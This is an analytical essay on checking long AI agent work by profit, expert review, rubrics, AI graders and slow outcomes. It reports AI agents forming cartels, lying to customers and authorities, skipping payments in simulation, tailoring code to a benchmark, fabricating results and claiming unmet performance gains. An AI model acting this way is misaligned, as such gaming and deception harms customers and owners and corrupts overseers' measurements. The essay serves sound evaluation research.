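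These results are reassuring about honest business but not about using profit as a check. An owner who saw only the balances couldn't tell which agents had cheated, and might choose badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, so an owner judging by money would rank it below them. Training on profit would reward whatever the less honest models did to earn more.

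The samples are small. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The simulation may also encourage bad behaviour. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Mona's emails to the Swedish authorities also suggest that a real setting doesn't prevent deception.

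Some of these costs eventually come back to the business. Customers who can't get a refund may stay away, and a regulator may impose a fine. Measuring profit over several years would therefore catch more misconduct than measuring it over one, but it would mean waiting even longer for the result. A business can also permanently keep the gains from a lie that nobody discovers. Andon Labs discovered the lies in its simulations by examining what the agents wrote.

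### Faster and cleaner tests

Running many businesses in parallel reduces noise without a long wait. If the agent and the human manager each ran 57 shops, ten days would yield as many days of sales as one pair of shops produces in 565. But the shops would differ, so the owner would need their past sales for comparison, or even more shops. At $100,000 each, the agent's 57 shops alone would need $5.7 million. Ten days is also too short to learn whether customers return. Andon Labs has opened its platform to other businesses partly to get many more real-world experiments than it could run itself, though businesses that volunteer may not be typical.

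Parallel runs cost much less in simulation, but five may still be too few. If final balances vary by 30% from run to run, five runs of each of two models give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if it is at least about 53%. Reporting only the best run would make the comparison less reliable, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

Random assignment deals with attribution. A chain could toss a coin each week to decide which of its shops the agent runs, so that season and location would affect agent-run and human-run shops equally on average. The results would still be noisy, as Lewis and Rao found. Decisions with lasting effects are also a problem, because if the agent hires a bad worker this week, the human manager inherits that worker the next. The method therefore suits prices and orders, which are easy to reverse, better than long-term strategy.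 Wiblin thinks Luna is weakest at strategy because it gives almost no thought to it.

Owners can also watch early indicators, such as complaints, empty shelves or the share of customers who come back. These change sooner than profit and often vary less. But someone has to establish that the indicator predicts profit, and an agent can improve it without improving the business. In Project Vend, refunds tripled and store credits doubled after Seymour Cash arrived, so the fall of about 80% in discounts was weaker evidence of discipline than it looked. A refund gives up the whole price, not just part of it as a discount does.

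Simulators reduce the delay the most. An agent can get through a year of simulated business quickly, and researchers can reset the simulation and try again, but the simulated customers, suppliers and officials may not behave like real ones. Andon Labs now builds what it calls digital clones, which copy the state of a real business into a simulation. The owner of a café could start 1,000 agents on the same Tuesday morning, with the same stock and unanswered emails. The starting point would match the real café, but the simulator would still generate everything after it. Checking whether a clone predicts the café's actual profit requires comparing simulated and real results over months of noisy sales.

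## Reports, analyses and designs that someone has to read

A market analysis has no simple measure of success comparable to a café's bank balance. If a report recommends selling in Brazil, the eventual profit depends on exchange rates, managers and luck as well as on the report. Legal memos, architectural drawings and long articles have the same problem. Software can check details, such as whether a cited court case exists or whether a door on a plan is wide enough for a wheelchair, but the client can't run a test to find out whether the work as a whole is good.

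Reports, analyses and designs are hard to check partly because many different answers can be good. Tests could show whether a copy of gotree worked because the original gave one right output for each command. But two good architects with the same plot and client will draw different houses, and neither drawing can be used to check the other.

A single mistake in this kind of work can also outweigh everything that is correct. A memo with 99 correct statements of law and one precedent that a higher court has since overturned may lead the client to file a hopeless case. To know whether an error matters, a checker has to understand which statements the advice depends on. Even work without errors may not suit its reader. An article on interest rates that suits an economist may be useless to someone choosing a mortgage.

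### Checking 200 facts

Wei, who predicted that AI will master whatever is easy to check, notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. He cites Brandolini's law, a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

If a checker needs five minutes per claim to find a source, read the passage and compare the two, a market report with 200 factual claims takes almost 17 hours to check. A human author might have spent a week writing the report, so checking it would still be quicker than writing it. But an AI agent might write it in an hour, and checking would then take almost 17 times as long.

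A report has to be extremely accurate before anyone can skip checking it. If a report makes 200 claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, it contains two errors on average and has only a 13% chance of containing none. For a 90% chance of no errors, each claim would need a 99.95% chance of being right.

Spot checks don't help much here. If two of the 200 claims are wrong, a checker who picks 20 at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of them. To raise that chance to 90%, the checker would have to read 137 claims, which takes more than 11 hours.

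A sensible reader would concentrate on the claims that support the recommendation. If there are 15 and each takes 20 minutes to check, the checking takes five hours, plus the time to read the report and find those claims. It would not reveal something the author left out, such as a coming change in Brazilian tax law, because the report contains no claim about it to check.

### Comparing the work with a professional's

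Readers can often tell which of two reports is better even when they can't say exactly what a good report contains. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, relies on such comparisons. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

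Removing the labels didn't hide everything. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

The graders agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other a winner. Two people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. The professionals therefore shared a standard, but a fairly loose one, much like the maintainers in METR's study of code changes. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons gives a reasonably steady score for a model, but a client with one report and one reader can't average out the disagreement.

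Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, about half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar" and 29% were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic. In the other 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

GDPval also provides a rare measurement of how long reading takes. On average, each of the 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, about a quarter as long. However, 109 minutes is too short to check 200 facts at the rate assumed above.

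Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much an expert saves by letting a model try first. The expert reviews the result and redoes the task if the model's version isn't better than a human's. With GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time, the average is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but with the review and the repairs, the gain falls to 12%. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to imaginary models as fast as GPT-5:

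| Model | Share of tasks where its work is better | Average time with review | Speed compared with working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| Imaginary | 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
| Imaginary | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

An expert who reads everything can't get a speedup much beyond 3.6 times, however good the model becomes. The comparison slightly understates AI's advantage, because the 404 minutes don't include the review that a professional's work usually gets too. It also overstates the advantage in one respect, because it ignores the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

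### Would a client accept it?

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them paid jobs by freelancers, along with the finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. The fields include architecture, video, audio and data analysis (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Three evaluators compare an AI agent's version with the human's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

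In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the top score had risen to 16.1%, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name, about twice the score of the next best model in its comparison.

GPT-5 scored 1.7% on this index, while professionals preferred its work to a human's in 39% of GDPval comparisons. The index's freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks and include much more design, video and 3D work. Whether AI "matches professionals" therefore depends heavily on which professionals and tasks a benchmark includes.

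Evaluators needed an average of only 11.4 minutes per project, for work that took a person 29 hours. Many of the failures were easy to see. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. About 18% of the deliveries had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Agents now succeed far more often, so fewer of their failures are likely to be this obvious, and the rest will probably take longer to find.

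The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. A better test is the harder task of comparing two AI versions, where evaluators could prefer either one or call a tie. They agreed on 57% of these comparisons, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

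The index also leaves out work that nobody can judge from the finished files. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs such as search-engine optimisation, where evaluators would have to wait for results. An agent that scored 100% might still do badly at those jobs.

### Turning quality into yes-or-no questions

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading work. Mazeika and colleagues tried writing one for each project and gave up, because an agent could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Rubrics remain popular because a grader can apply them quickly and consistently.

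*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks that workers in 35 occupations would like to hand over to AI. Each task has a rubric, with an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. In one task, a reporter has to compare several years of water-quality data with official limits and identify the communities most at risk. The criteria form chains, and an agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. An agent that found the right measurement but compared it with the wrong limit would get nothing for that chain.

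This scoring is demanding because an agent that meets each criterion 90% of the time would complete a chain of five only 59% of the time. That is probably one reason GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench, although it matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons. The JobBench tasks also contain conflicting sources that the agent has to reconcile. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%.

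Writing the criteria took several rounds of work. People from the relevant occupations, recruited through the websites Prolific and Upwork, sketched the tasks, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into files, instructions and criteria. An AI auditor looked for inconsistencies, and the human annotators removed weak criteria. Several agents then attempted each task, which stayed in the benchmark only if their combined attempts satisfied more than 90% of its rubric. About 71% of the tasks remained after the whole process.

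The trial with agents removes criteria that nobody could meet, but it can also remove tasks that people can do and current AI can't. Those tasks would best show what a professional adds.

Once the rubric exists, an AI judge can grade a full run of the benchmark for about $2. But if an expert needs ten minutes to write and test each criterion, 36 criteria take six hours, more than three times as long as an average GDPval review. A client who wants one market report would therefore save time by reading it.

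### Applying the criteria and choosing them

Grading with a rubric can fail because the grader applies a criterion wrongly, or because the criteria don't capture what makes the work good. Most tests of AI graders measure only whether the grader applies the criteria correctly.

Li and colleagues compared a cheap AI judge for JobBench with one that cost about 20 times as much and found that the overall scores differed by at most 0.7 points. This is only modest evidence that the cheap judge applies the criteria correctly, because two AI judges can make the same mistakes, and their average scores can match even when their individual verdicts differ. It isn't evidence that an expert would have chosen those criteria.

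Results Anthropic published for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, suggest that the choice of criteria matters a great deal. The test gives each model a rubric score and an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Two models had almost the same rubric score, 61.8% and 61.2%, but their Elo ratings were 1611 and 1800. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the higher-rated model would win about three comparisons in four. The comparisons must reflect something the rubric leaves out, which could be better judgment or just better presentation. The scores don't show which.

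It is hard to make grading criteria both easy to apply and complete. JobBench requires each criterion to be so clear that two graders couldn't reasonably disagree about it. Its criteria could therefore include "the report uses the current import tariff" but not "the advice is wise".

### AI graders with hidden facts

Cunningham predicts that documents will increasingly come with a checklist of properties that AI models have confirmed: the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new, and the writing is readable. If the models' judgments were reliable, a quick outcome check would replace much of the reading.

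The simplest AI grader reads two pieces of work and picks the better one. Patwardhan and colleagues trained such a grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random choices would score 56%, so the grader had only about two thirds of the experts' advantage over chance. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

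A grader does better when it knows some of the answers. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, had AI agents set up 200 real software applications and create more than 10,000 tasks in them. In one task, an agent has to write a report on a visit to a clinical trial site. The data file lists 14 patients assigned to treatment, of whom 3 have finished and 2 have dropped out, so the report should give 9 active patients. The grading works like this:

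1. A coding agent reads the scripts that set up the task and extracts facts the grader will need, such as the 9 active patients. The agent doing the task never sees this list.
2. An AI model uses the facts to write a weighted checklist. One item asks whether the number of active patients is correct.
3. The grader goes through the screenshots of the agent's work and marks each item as done or not done.
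4. It also looks for cheating. If the agent made up results or bypassed the software, the score is zero.

On 60 attempts, this grader agreed with people 93.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded. A model that only gave a pass or fail agreed 81.7% of the time. The improvement could come from the hidden facts, the checklist or both, because the simpler grader had neither. An outcome check that runs code isn't necessarily more reliable than one that reads. Programs that an AI model wrote to check the work agreed with people only 43.3% of the time, mostly because the programs couldn't read the files the agents had produced.

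The hidden facts are available because somebody built the task around known data. Nobody has a list of the right answers for a new report on the Brazilian market, and compiling one would be a large part of writing the report.

### Checking each claim against its source

A grader without hidden answers can still look up the evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built Sauron, a system that uses a rubric to check an agent's files and the record of its actions. In one example, an agent updates a household budget report, and the rubric requires the total spent at Amazon to match the account data. One AI model finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data, and notes where it found each figure. The system then retrieves both passages again and compares the numbers with the model's notes. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model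 sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't affect its judgment. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't find.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 jobs done by a personal-assistant agent, using 2,586 criteria that people had already judged as met or unmet. Sauron's F1 score was 0.96, which combines the share of unmet criteria it caught (97%) with the share of criteria it marked unmet that were in fact unmet (94%). A grader given only the agent's answer scored no higher than 0.70 with any of eight AI models, which suggests that an agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for judging it.

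About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so these figures imply roughly 23 false passes and 48 false rejections. Grading the whole set cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion.

At that price and accuracy, checking the market report's 200 claims would cost about $23. If ten were wrong, the system would flag nearly all of them, plus about five that were right. A person could recheck those 15 claims in 75 minutes instead of spending 17 hours on all 200. The system would still have about a 26% chance of missing at least one wrong claim, but this is far better than checking a random sample of 20.

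The market report would probably be harder, though. The personal-assistant jobs took place in a simulated environment built with complete and correct account data. Published figures on the Brazilian market may be out of date or contradict one another. A system that matches claims to sources can confirm that the author copied a figure correctly even when the source is wrong. It also can't check whether the author chose the right figures unless the rubric covers that.

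### Checking without a rubric or an answer key

In *VeriHarness*, a model attempts the same task ten times and then checks the attempts against the source files, without hidden facts or a rubric. It looks for evidence to settle disagreements between the attempts and tries to disprove what they all agree on. In an illustrative case, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft, while a third reports 120 million from the final accounts. The model establishes which document is current and also finds that all three attempts gave the figure in dollars instead of euros. A fresh copy of the model then chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

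Across five benchmarks of office and professional work, this raised the average score by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. A majority vote added less than one point for either model. These gains are useful, but the ten attempts often included much better work. If the checker had always chosen the best attempt, Flash would have gained 15.5 points and Opus 13.5. Its actual choices, before any corrections, gained 4.4 and 4.1 points, less than a third as much.

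### Errors that the writer and the grader share

When all ten of Opus 4.8's attempts at tasks in banking, law and consulting agreed on a value, the value was wrong 34% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of being right, unanimous right answers would outnumber unanimous wrong ones by nearly 5,000 to one. The actual ratio was about two to one, so the model evidently makes the same mistake every time on some questions.

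When every attempt makes the same mistake, a checker based on the same model is likely to make it too. VeriHarness gained 6.1 points by choosing among attempts that disagreed, but only 0.6 points when they agreed. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the checker had tested an earlier, correct result and had not reached the later step that contained the error.

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, has a similar weakness. It agreed less with human experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own output. A company using such a grader to compare its own model with a competitor's could get a biased result.

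Using a different model as the grader helps somewhat. When Aggarwal and colleagues compared AI auditors on ten of their software set-ups, a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per set-up than the model that had done the work. In one case, the original model accepted patient data as realistic, but the other model inspected the code and found that the data was made up, despite comments attributing it to health agencies. Most of the extra problems were minor, and both kinds of audit caught all the critical ones.

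Teaching a checker where to look can also help. VeriHarness uses a library of known mistakes and ways to test for them. When the model wrote its own library from past failures, it scored 11 points higher on new banking, law and consulting tasks than it did with no library. One lesson in that library was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the other attempts. Writing the library required feedback from graders who used expert-written rubrics, so people still had to decide what counted as good work on the practice tasks.

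## Research directions and arguments that only experts can judge

The experts who write rubrics for banking or law tasks generally know what a good answer contains, but there may be nobody who knows this yet for a research proposal. Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two six-month projects. Reading the proposals takes an hour, but it may take years to learn whether the chosen project was worth doing. The laboratory will probably never learn whether the other would have been, because nobody will run it. If an agent picks a pointless question and works on it flawlessly, the work can pass every check and still waste the six months.

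Philosophical arguments are even harder to check. An experiment eventually produces a result, but no event is likely to settle whether an argument about free will is sound.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a few tasks that only experts can judge. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs on whether METR could use them in its own research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that none was good enough. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

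Models are getting better at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". METR still wouldn't use any of the designs, so a design can apparently clear the bar without being useful.

Researchers learn something new about AI models from a useful evaluation, and keep learning from it as the models improve. Experts can't fully judge from a design whether an evaluation will be useful in this way. AI companies relied on SWE-bench Verified for well over a year before OpenAI audited it and exposed its flaws. If METR's staff had approved a design, they might also have changed their minds later.

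The philosophy task is difficult for a different reason. A grader can't look up the correct score for an argument, so the standard has to come from people's judgments. A model might depart from that standard because it missed a fallacy, which is plainly a mistake. It might also give a doubtful premise more weight than the human readers did, in which case it isn't obvious who is wrong.

METR acknowledges that it has few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Small numbers matter even when the result is zero. If staff read ten designs by one model and reject them all, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 rejections the limit would be about 3%, but somebody would have had to read 100 designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.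 Epoch AI found a similar shortfall on more ordinary work: none of six leading models met its standard for employees on real tasks from its own office, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Choosing between safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a narrower skill, telling which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many in answer to questions reverse-engineered from 93 human proposals. Four experienced safety researchers read each set of three proposals, scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion.

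The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at other work but did about as well as a coin toss on this task. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, as a model guessing at random usually would.

Even Fable 5's lead over chance is uncertain. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and the best of ten guessing models would average about 58%. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand tries, so the model probably has some ability to judge proposals. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give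 too much weight to how well each one answers it, though a proposal that sticks closely to the question can still be a bad use of six months.

Skill at coding doesn't seem to guarantee good judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a model sees a partly finished task and picks between two ways to continue. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 11 models on this benchmark but eighth on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked tenth on the judgment benchmark, though it was fifth on the coding test. With only 11 models, however, the correlation between the two rankings could be anywhere from near zero to very strong.

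### What 77% agreement implies

The 77% measures how often researchers agree. Nobody knows how often they are right, because nobody has carried out the projects. But we can work out what their agreement would imply under some simple assumptions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

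agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 77%, p is about 87%. Around 12 of the benchmark's 92 labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge of research would score about 87%. A model that scored 95% would have learned to predict the researchers' mistakes.

| Preferences compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
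| Benchmark pairs | 77% | 87% |
| The 50 benchmark pairs where another researcher scored both proposals | 83% | 91% |

Before the discussion, agreement was barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two in the other discussion pair, so the improvement isn't just the result of people persuading one another. Some disagreements were trivial, such as one person misreading a proposal, and a conversation can clear those up, but others were about whether a technique would work.

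But some of the improvement occurs because the benchmark leaves out close calls and choices that the researchers felt unsure about. Laboratories most need advice on those cases, and for them 53% may be a better estimate than 77%.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubts that this is enough for a considered opinion. The commenter suspects that the models could also have done better with web search and more time to reason.

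Asking more researchers helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority of three who are each right 87% of the time will be right 95% of the time. If each is right only 62% of the time, it takes about 27 of them to reach 90%. At ten minutes per proposal, 27 people could compare two proposals in nine hours of combined work, which is reasonable before a six-month project. But their mistakes may not be independent. If a whole field overrates the same fashionable technique, its members will agree more often despite being less accurate, and asking more of them won't help.

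More careful reviewing doesn't remove the disagreement. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, followed up on the papers in 2021, they found that reviewers' scores correlated somewhat with later citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

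If that holds more widely, expert reading is better for filtering out weak ideas than for finding the best one. METR's rejection of every AI-designed evaluation would then be more trustworthy than its approval of a few would have been.

### A disputed discovery in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 agents running on Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses.

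CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria. A bacterium stores short pieces of viral DNA, separated by a repeated sequence, and its enzymes use copies of these pieces to recognise and cut matching DNA. Biologists have turned one of the enzymes into a widely used tool for editing genes.

A database search can confirm that a pattern exists. Anyone with the same data can rerun the search, see whether the pattern turns up in samples that different laboratories collected, and compare the neighbouring genes with those of known enzymes. This outcome check takes fairly little work, but it can't establish what the system does. A gene that looks like one for a cutting enzyme may do something else, or may have stopped working long ago. To find out, biologists have to make the protein and test it on possible targets. In early October the function of the new system was still unknown.

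The history of CRISPR shows how long this can take. Japanese researchers described the repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for. When Francisco Mojica worked out that many of the pieces between them came from viruses, four journals rejected the paper before a fifth published it in 2005. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses, and researchers first demonstrated a programmable cutting tool in 2012. An expert who gave the 1987 observation a low score would have judged sensibly on the evidence available but badly underestimated its importance.

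Other researchers soon disputed whether Anthropic's finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

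No search of published work could have prevented this dispute, because the team in Copenhagen had not published its results. That team was best placed to object, but it also had a stake in the answer. A neutral biologist could compare the two sets of sequences to see whether the findings match, and dated records could show who had theirs first. To find out how much the agents did alone, someone would have to read their instructions and logs.

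None of this affects whether the enzyme system is real. If the two groups did find it independently, it is more likely to be real, though Anthropic then has a weaker claim to have discovered something new.

### Waiting for events

Experts agree so weakly that one could refuse to treat their opinion as a check and instead wait to see whether other people repeat an experiment, build on it or ignore it. Those actions don't depend on what a reviewer thought after ten minutes with the proposal.

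For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six AI models read the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The benchmark compares these proposals with what researchers in those fields published about a year later, in 2026. One person spending ten minutes on each proposal would need about seven and a half working years to read them all. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

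A mismatch doesn't prove that a proposal is bad, since the model might have found something everyone else overlooked. So experts also reviewed some of the proposals without knowing which were AI-written. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak. But the experts belong to the same research communities that produced the papers, so they may share the same blind spots. Mojica's paper would have been hard to judge by either check in 2004.

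The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Part of the gap in expected success may be due to selection, because failed projects often never become papers. Even so, quick reading is risky, because a hurried reader is likely to rely on presentation.

Citations are another slow check that needs no panel of experts. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark that ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations. Its developers consider this a decent measure of how much a paper helped other researchers make progress. But wrong results can be highly cited too. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that papers in leading psychology, economics and general science journals that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and that the gap remained after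 the failed replications were published. Replication is a better check on whether a result is true, but it doesn't measure whether the result is useful.

Slow checks also make it hard to identify who has good judgment. Suppose 20% of the projects one adviser picks succeed, and 10% of another's. Each adviser would need to have picked about 200 projects for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, by the same standard as for the two shops. Few people choose that many in a career. And if a laboratory runs only the proposals its advisers like, it never learns which good ones they turned down. It could find out by occasionally running a rejected proposal picked at random, though most of these would probably fail.

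Forecasts can shorten the wait. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 but haven't made public. A model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The answer already exists, so nobody has to wait for it, and the model can't have memorised it from a published paper. The test is so small that a model answering yes or no at random for one hypothesis per experiment would get 15 or more of the 21 right about 4% of the time. It also doesn't measure whether a hypothesis was worth testing, and the easiest results to predict are often the least interesting.

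A laboratory could ask its own experts for the same kind of forecast before every experiment. One project can contain dozens of experiments, so the lab would learn whose predictions to trust much sooner than if it counted successful projects. Philosophy usually has no result to forecast, so readers have little to rely on except one another's objections.

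## Long tasks sorted by the check they allow

A mathematician with Lean can ignore everything except a theorem's statement and definitions, while someone judging a philosophical argument has to read all of it. Most long tasks fall somewhere between the two. Five questions help to place them:

1. Was success fully stated before the work began?
2. Can somebody run the check on demand?
3. How often does the check pass bad work?
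4. Does it hold up when the agent works towards it?
5. What is left to read?

A formal theorem states exactly what its proof must show, and an old circuit defines exactly what a smaller replacement must compute. Ariane 5's software also had a specification, but it left out the new rocket's trajectory. An order to make a profit doesn't list what the owner would forbid. People often find out what they wanted from a report or research project only when they read the result. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tries to measure this by having scientists read anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and counting how many of their criticisms were covered by a rubric prepared beforehand. Criticisms the rubric missed can become new criteria, so the definition of success may keep growing after the work is done.

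Tests and proof checkers can be run at any time, while a shop's profit takes months to measure. It also matters who can run the check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that agents do far better when they can easily check their own work than when only their developers can. An agent that can write and run tests can recover from bad decisions by trying again. Its author had agents do what looked like three to twelve months of human work on each of two large software projects. The agents needed an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, and the code they produced was poor.

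Rates of false passes are harder to compare. Lean's kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, whereas METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests. That share depends on the agent as well as the tests. Nobody knows the rate for research proposals.

Optimizing for a check does no harm when passing the check is the whole goal. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A smaller hexagon is a better answer, even if the method is useless for any other problem. A speed test only covers part of the goal, because users also want the program to run fast on new data. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up 12 slow programs. One agent studied how the benchmark exercised a program and tailored the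 code to it, making the program extremely fast under test but not in general. Hidden tests of the output weren't enough to rule this out, so experts read the suspicious runs. They had to use judgment, since tailoring a program to one fixed workload can also be good engineering.

The reading left over ranges from a theorem's statement to an entire report.

I'd expect an incomplete statement of success to be the hardest weakness to repair.

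If a check is slow, an owner can wait for it, and if it is unreliable, an expert can read the work that passes. But running a check more often or guarding it better won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

### Six more kinds of task

When an agent speeds up a program, we can check the result by comparing its outputs with the old version's and timing both. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) assembled 498 such tasks automatically from past improvements to nine public projects, so building the check can take little manual work. In practice, however, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, found that only 11% of 1,262 performance fixes by coding agents came with a performance test or benchmark. They re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed gain, 3 fell short of it, and 9 had no significant effect or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed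 what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover.

Moving a database allows a similar comparison between old and new. Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026), in *AptMQL-Bench*, used coding agents to move 21 databases to a system that organises data differently. Mechanical conversion had failed on 6 of them and silently dropped up to 25.9% of the rows in others. The agents wrote pairs of queries, one for each system, that had to return the same results. The queries covered only what was in the new design, so a script also searched every column of the old database for values missing from the new one. A reviewer estimated spending about 27 minutes per database on the design and these checks. Reviewing 1,444 rewritten queries, at 30 to 60 seconds each, would have taken another 12 to 24 hours.

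The comparison needs a working copy of the old system, which the Oracle migration tool in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) lacked. The comparison also covers only the data. When the British bank TSB moved to a new platform in 2018, the data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately and disrupted service at every branch. The Bank of England reports that regulators fined TSB £48.65 million and that the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

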